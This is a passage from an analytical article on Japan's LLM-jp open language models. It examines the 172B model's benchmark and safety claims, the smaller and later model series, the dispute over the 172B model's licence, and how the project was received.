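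| Model | Tokens | llm-jp-eval, base | llm-jp-eval, fine-tuned | MT-Bench, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta1 | 0.7T | 0.517 | 0.570 | 5.14 |
| beta2 | 1.4T | 0.542 | 0.602 | 6.72 |
| Final | 2.1T | 0.543 | 0.613 | 7.57 |

The 172B base model's average score hardly improved in the last third of pre-training. Yuto Nishida, Oda, Miyao and colleagues (2025) tested hundreds of snapshots from the LLM-jp-3 models and found that the 172B model's average levelled off at around one trillion tokens, while most of the smaller models kept improving. Its scores on multiple choice, logical inference and question answering fell towards the end, and the 13B model was better at identifying entities in a text. The researchers did not identify a cause. Having too few training tokens per parameter would not by itself explain why the average stopped rising.

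Their study also shows that early gains can be misleading. Between one and ten billion tokens of training, the models learned to answer multiple-choice questions with one of the permitted options, which raised their scores to about what a program would get by always giving the most common answer. Only the larger models did clearly better than that, much later in training.

Since the base model had stopped improving, most of the gain after beta2 probably came from better fine-tuning. The model's MT-Bench score rose far above the 3.68 of the best version 2.0 model, but it still scored much lower in mathematics (3.75) and coding (4.85) than in humanities (9.56).

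NII's main claim was that the model had surpassed GPT-3.5. The fine-tuned model scored 0.613 on llm-jp-eval, compared with 0.590 for GPT-3.5, and 0.669 compared with 0.653 on the leaderboard software that GENIAC used to assess its projects. The base model scored only 0.543 on llm-jp-eval, so the lead there depends on fine-tuning. LLM-jp did not list jaster among the tuning data this time, which makes the result more meaningful than version 1.0's high llm-jp-eval scores.

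Even so, 0.023 is a small lead. According to the model card, NII used 100 examples from the development split, apparently 100 per dataset. By a rough calculation, the standard error of each average is near 0.01, so the lead could be partly chance. The lead also comes from a test that LLM-jp designed and ran itself. The GENIAC result makes it more credible that the two models were at a similar level, but its margin is even smaller.

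The absolute scores also depend on how NII set up the test. In November, NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B beta2* reported 0.547 for beta2 and 0.538 for GPT-3.5, also on version 1.4.1. The later model card gives beta2 0.602. The difference is probably due to code generation, a category that NII left out of the later figures. Adding it as an eleventh category with a score of zero would lower beta2's score from 0.602 to 0.547 and GPT-3.5's from 0.590 to 0.536. The ranking stays the same either way, but comparing a November score with a December one would suggest progress that had not happened.

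GPT-3.5 was also an old target, since the version in NII's November comparison dates from June 2023, a year and a half before the 172B model came out. NEDO's summary, written during training, predicted that the finished model would pass GPT-3.5 and come close to GPT-4. The model narrowly passed GPT-3.5. As for GPT-4, the base model levelled off instead of continuing to improve as the project had expected.

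On safety, NII reported that 7 of the 172B model's 181 answers to AnswerCarefully questions (3.9%) failed its criteria, and that this was better than OpenAI's gpt-4-0613. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 8%. The announcement did not give GPT-4's figure, but NII later tested GPT-4 and smaller LLM-jp-3 models with GPT-4o as judge. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 13.2% of the questions, against 6.5% for the 13B instruct3 model, which makes the claim about the 172B model plausible. However, LLM-jp's models, unlike GPT-4, again had the advantage of training on AnswerCarefully.

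The 172B model gave unsafe answers 3.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% in version 2.0's best result, but the two figures can't be compared directly. The older figure comes from human raters and only 61 questions. In its announcement of the 172B model, NII does not say who or what graded the answers, and the questions and criteria may have differed. The new model is very probably safer, since it had more safety examples and preference training aimed at harmlessness, but these figures don't show by how much.

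### The smaller models and LLM-jp-3.1

LLM-jp-3 also includes models with 150 million, 440 million, 980 million, 1.8 billion, 3.7 billion, 7.2 billion and 13 billion parameters. All were trained on the same 2.1 trillion tokens, which makes the family useful for studying the effect of size. In February 2025 NII completed the set with two kinds of fine-tuned model, instruct2 and instruct3. According to NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 Series Instruct2 and Instruct3*, the instruct2 models were fine-tuned on instructions and answers. The instruct3 models were then also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which made them much safer than the instruct2 models and about as useful. Other AI models wrote much of the tuning data, whereas version 2.0 had relied mainly on human-written examples and translations.

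In both of his talks, Oda described the base model 8x13B, rather than the 172B model, as LLM-jp's best so far, comparable with GPT-3.5 even without tuning. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which parts of each layer exist in eight versions, called experts. The model selects two of them for each token, so it uses only about 22 billion of its 73 billion parameters at a time. LLM-jp built it from LLM-jp-3-13B and trained it on another 2.1 trillion tokens. By the same six-operations rule, the two stages of training together took about a fifth as much computing as the 172B model.

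Some of this work ran on ABCI 3.0, the successor to the machine used for the 175B trial. According to an ABCI project summary, LLM-jp used it between January and March 2025 to find good learning rates for the 8x13B model, test z-loss, and continue training to improve mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

LLM-jp-3.1, released in May 2025, took that last idea further. LLM-jp continued pre-training three existing models on 400 billion more tokens, about 90 billion of which were instructions paired with responses. Developers call this stage mid-training. The fine-tuned versions, instruct4, were much better at conversation but gave more unsafe answers. The table's figures come from NII's *llm-jp-3.1-13b*. GPT-4o was the judge for both tests, so the MT-Bench scores are not comparable with those of the 172B model above.

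| Size | MT-Bench, instruct3 | MT-Bench, instruct4 | Unsafe answers, instruct3 | Unsafe answers, instruct4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 4.64 | 6.30 | 12.2% | 24.3% |
| 13B | 6.21 | 7.37 | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| 8x13B | 6.60 | 7.50 | 4.3% | 11.6% |

The two larger models slightly outscored gpt-4-0613, which got 7.29 on MT-Bench, but Qwen3-14B, a Chinese model about the size of LLM-jp's 13B, got 8.00. LLM-jp changed the mid-training, the tuning data and the DPO method at once, so the table can't show which change made the models less safe. It also brought jaster back into the tuning data, so any llm-jp-eval scores for instruct4 need the same caution as those for version 1.0.

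LLM-jp did not make a 3.1 version of the 172B model. It next experimented with training much smaller models on far more text. In November 2025, Jun Suzuki presented results for models with 1.3 billion and 7.7 billion parameters trained on 19.1 trillion tokens, nine times as many as LLM-jp had used for any model in the original LLM-jp-3 series.

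## How open the models are and how they were received

LLM-jp has largely kept its promise to publish everything. The main exception is the 172B model, which NII announced as fully open but released under a much tighter licence than the smaller models. In *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告*, a progress report to the education ministry, Kurohashi (2026) wrote that publishing training data and recipes has scientific value because other researchers can use them to work out how LLMs operate.

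### What LLM-jp published

| Release | Licence for the models | Also published |
|---|---|---|
| 13B v2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Training data, code |
| LLM-jp-3, up to 13B | Apache 2.0 | Corpus v3, tuning data, code |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | Special terms | The same corpus and tuning data, two previews, two failed models |
| LLM-jp-4 | Apache 2.0 | Corpus v4.1, tuning data, checkpoints for two base models |
| LLM-jp-4.1 | Apache 2.0 | New tuning data |

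Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the work if they keep the licence and copyright notices.

NII says it published the LLM-jp-3 tuning data and code in February 2025. The release included the DPO preference data, which was due "soon" according to the 172B model card two months earlier. NII also released instruction-tuned versions of the two failed 172B models.

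NII does not seem to have released the 172B model's checkpoints, the snapshots it saved during training. When the model came out, NII said it had kept a checkpoint for every 1,000 of the 292,812 training steps, or about 290 in all, and planned to release them. In November 2026, LLM-jp's list of releases, *Release*, had links to checkpoints for two LLM-jp-4 base models but none for the 172B model. The 172B checkpoints could be available somewhere else, since the list also omits the failed models, which are public. If they aren't, outsiders have only the two previews and the final model.

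That limits outside research on how the model learned. The learning-curve study by Nishida, Oda, Miyao and colleagues depended on checkpoints saved during training, but Oda and Miyao both work on the project, so the study supports saving checkpoints more than it supports publishing them.

### Who can get the training text

LLM-jp did not write most of its training text, so it can't simply put all of it under one licence. NII (2025) said LLM-jp's corpora are free of charge but the licence differs from one part to another. LLM-jp also gives each collection of text a release level, which Oda explained in the October 2025 lecture.

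| Level | What LLM-jp may do with the text |
|---|---|
| L1 | Train on it, make it searchable and redistribute it |
| L2 | Train on it and make it searchable |
| L3 | Train on it, but not show it to anyone outside LLM-jp |
| LX | Use it for testing only |
| LZ | Nothing (this level includes illegal data) |

LLM-jp trains on text from the first three levels. Sado (2023), in *Cases that forced the AI industry to recognize the misuse*, pointed out that Japanese copyright law lets developers train on copyrighted material without a licence. That permission does not cover republishing the material, which is probably why L3 exists.

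Outsiders could not fully reproduce a model trained on L2 or L3 text. Oda did not say how much of each corpus falls into each level. NII describes the 172B model's training data as public, and NEDO links to it. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), the developers chose text for LLM-jp-4 that third parties can obtain.

### Was the 172B model the largest of its kind?

In English, NII called the 172B model the largest in the world among models with public parameters and training data. Its Japanese announcement (NII, 2024) uses *sekai saidai kibo*, "of the world's largest scale", which can also mean "among the largest".

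BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022 built by the BigScience project, has 176 billion parameters, according to SK Telecom. It is about 2% larger than LLM-jp's largest model, so NII's English claim is true only if BLOOM's training data doesn't count as public. BigScience released a large part of BLOOM's training corpus, ROOTS, but not all of it. NII's claim is therefore defensible if "public" means the whole corpus, but the looser Japanese wording is safer.

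The condition about training data also excludes larger models whose developers published only the parameters. In the same year, the Japanese company SB Intuitions released Sarashina2-8x70B, which has 465 billion parameters and a non-commercial licence, according to LLM-jp's list of Japanese models.

The weakest part of the claim is that the model is "open". The licence for NII's 172B base model does not let people redistribute it, whereas BLOOM's licence does, though it bans certain uses.

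### The licence dispute

METI's GENIAC plan had promised a release open to commercial use, and NII's final terms, *「LLM-jp-3 172B」利用規約*, allow it. Anyone who wants the base model must apply to NII for individual permission. Approved users may modify the model and build paid services on it, and NII claims no rights over the output. However, they may not redistribute the model or any modified version, or let customers obtain it directly.

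Under these terms, a company could run a paid chatbot on the 172B model but not install the model on a client's own servers. A university team could publish scores for its own fine-tuned version, but could not release that version for others to check.

The terms also ban using the model for medical acts, which they define to include health advice, or to give legal or financial advice unless it comes from a qualified professional. Users may not do anything that might cause "inconvenience" to a third party, which could cover almost any complaint. They must also compensate NII for any damage it suffers from their use of the model.

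Three months earlier, NII's *LLM-jp-3 172B beta1 Terms of Use* had also required approval and banned the same uses, but they allowed approved users to redistribute the preview and modified versions of it under the same terms. The final licence removed that right.

The fine-tuned version, instruct3, was easier to access. In its release notice, LLM-jp mentioned approval only for the base model, and instruct3 has separate terms of use. Instruct2, which NII released later, has the same licence as the base model.

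Neither the release announcement nor the terms gives a reason for the restrictions. Worry about misuse and legal liability may explain them, though this is a guess. NII warned at the release that it could not guarantee safety, and it kept the approval requirement for the base model, which has no safety tuning. But such worry doesn't explain why, between September and December, NII dropped the right to redistribute. Rights in the training data are an unlikely explanation for the restrictions, because NII trained the smaller models on the same text and released them under Apache 2.0.

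Oda acknowledged in the lecture that the 172B model had a restricted licence although NII had announced it as an open model, and that the release "received negative attention from public audience". At the time LLM-jp had no written licensing policy and decided each case through discussion. Oda did not name or quote any critics, so it is hard to tell how many people objected or what they wanted.

A similar objection had come up in Japan before. Sado, who works on open-source licensing, had described an incident from August 2023, when the Matsuo Laboratory at the University of Tokyo released its model Weblab-10B under a licence that barred commercial use. People who work on open source don't consider a model with such limits open source, however much else its developer publishes.

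The 172B model is hard to classify under a G7 scheme with four tiers of AI openness, as summarised by the technology analysis firm RedMonk. The top tier requires open training data and an open-source licence for everything. The bottom tier, "weights available", is for models whose parameters are public but whose licence restricts their use. The 172B model's training data is open, as the top tier requires, but its licence restricts use, as in the bottom tier.

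LLM-jp changed its licensing policy in March 2025 and will in principle not use restrictive licences for future releases, according to NII's *Establishment of Guidelines on Licensing for LLM-jp Deliverables*. Oda described Apache 2.0 as the standard licence for its models from then on. In November 2026, LLM-jp's list of releases still marked the 172B base model and both 172B previews as restricted.

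The dispute does not seem to have done lasting damage to the project's reputation among open-source advocates. In its *Public Proposal for Building an Open AI Society and Digital Sovereignty* (2025), Open Source Group Japan asked the government to make publicly funded AI developers release their models, code and training data under open-source terms, and cited LLM-jp as a positive precedent.

LLM-jp also came up in an international debate over what "open-source AI" should mean. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, was drafting a definition for AI. In *Open Weights or Open Source AI?*, a discussion on the OSI forum, one participant wanted to require public training data and an open-source licence for the parameters, and cited NII's model as proof that a system could meet both requirements. The final 172B model's licence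 would not have met the second requirement.

### Outside tests and users

There is little independent evidence of how good LLM-jp-3 is. Most published scores come from LLM-jp or NII, and many come from tests that LLM-jp designed.

The most useful outside comparison is with Swallow, a Japanese project that further trains foreign models such as Llama on Japanese. In June 2025, the Swallow project (2025) compared the Japanese and English skills of models including one from LLM-jp-3. It recommended two of its own models to users who need strong Japanese. A presentation from AIST, which lists Swallow's releases up to February 2026, describes most of them as the best open models in Japanese at the time. These are the developers' own judgements, so they do not settle which approach is better.

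Still, adapted models probably have an advantage. Oda's lecture gives 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen3, compared with 2.1 trillion for LLM-jp-3. A team that starts from a foreign model benefits from all that training without having to repeat it, but it usually can't inspect the original data.

Press and industry reactions are easier to find for LLM-jp-4, but they are not very independent. JST's news item mainly describes the models and uses a chart from NII. The education ministry published a slide from a committee meeting that described the online reaction as clearly positive (MEXT, 2026). According to the slide, companies valued the Apache licence and being able to run the models on their own machines. One company, GMO Connect, reported 93% accuracy when it used the larger model to extract structured data from business documents. The slide was part of a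 presentation about a project the ministry funds, and it mentions no criticism.

Some companies use the models. In June 2026, SAKURA Internet listed the fine-tuned LLM-jp-3.1 8x13B among the models in its commercial AI services, alongside models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Microsoft. SAKURA was already involved in the project, having supplied most of the computing for the 172B model. The list did not include the 172B model. Its licence would have allowed such a service, but the 8x13B model is much cheaper to run.

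The 172B model also drew some interest. The page for NII's instruct3 version recorded 1,606 downloads in one month in spring 2025, though one user can download a model many times and may never use it.

NII also ran a tuning competition with LLM-jp models, which ABCI described in a project summary. One task was to make a model better at mathematics. Teams could enter a closed track or an open one, which emphasised transparency and reproducibility, and only open-track teams could receive free computing. The top three teams all received it, scored 92.3%, 84.7% and 82.9%, and then published their data and instructions for reproducing the results. The summary concludes that free computing helped, which is plausible, but the strongest teams may also have been the most likely to apply for it.

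### LLM-jp-4 and LLM-jp-4.1

NII released the first LLM-jp-4 models on 3 April 2026. One has about 8 billion parameters. The other, 32B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion parameters, of which it uses roughly 3 billion at a time. Both can handle about 65,000 tokens at once, 16 times as many as LLM-jp-3.

The biggest change was the amount of training text, which rose to about 11.7 trillion tokens, between five and six times as many as for LLM-jp-3, according to ABCI. The smaller model was trained on almost 1,400 tokens per parameter, compared with 12 for the 172B model. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it still took only a little over a quarter as much computation as training the 172B model.

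Much of the added text was English, which had not hurt Japanese scores in earlier trials. LLM-jp also tested five other changes to the corpus. Trying every combination would have meant training 32 models at a cost of millions of yen each, so the team trained eight, choosing the mix of changes in each so that it could estimate the average effect of every change separately. Only one change, adding a collection of mathematical text called MegaMath, had a clear benefit. Eight runs can't fully separate the effect of one change from the way two others interact, so the result doesn't prove that the other four were useless.

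LLM-jp also changed the learning rate schedule. For LLM-jp-3, the rate fell gradually throughout training. For LLM-jp-4, the team kept it high for most of the run and lowered it near the end, after this worked better in long trials.

On Japanese MT-Bench, the 8B model scored 7.54 and the 32B-A3B model 7.82. NII compared them with GPT-4o (7.29), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b (7.33) and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (7.14). On llm-jp-eval, the new models scored about the same as gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B.

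LLM-jp-4's lead over GPT-4o is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o was almost two years old by then and the LLM-jp-4 models can reason at length before they answer. The headline scores come from the medium reasoning setting. LLM-jp reports that at the low setting, the 8B model scored 7.23, slightly below GPT-4o. A stronger model in the same table scored 8.98 at its high setting. LLM-jp-4 is competitive with other small open models but well behind the best systems.

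The models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, and ABCI's summary describes them as meeting the definition of open-source AI that the OSI completed in 2024. NII's claim that these models are open matches their licence, unlike its claim about the 172B model.

LLM-jp-4.1 followed on 28 September 2026. According to NII's *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026), the new version improves the later stages of training and comes in three sizes, including a 33-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token. The new models are better at mathematics and science and can call external software tools. They also give shorter answers than LLM-jp-4, which tended to add unrequested information. NII measured the gains with the Swallow project's test software, but its announcement compares the models only with LLM-jp-4, so it doesn't show how much they narrowed the gap to the strongest models.

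NII published the new tuning data and planned to offer the models, mainly to researchers, through an online service on mdx. It is now developing LLM-jp-4.2, which it also intends to release openly. To make this version better at reasoning and at using tools to carry out tasks, NII is using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.
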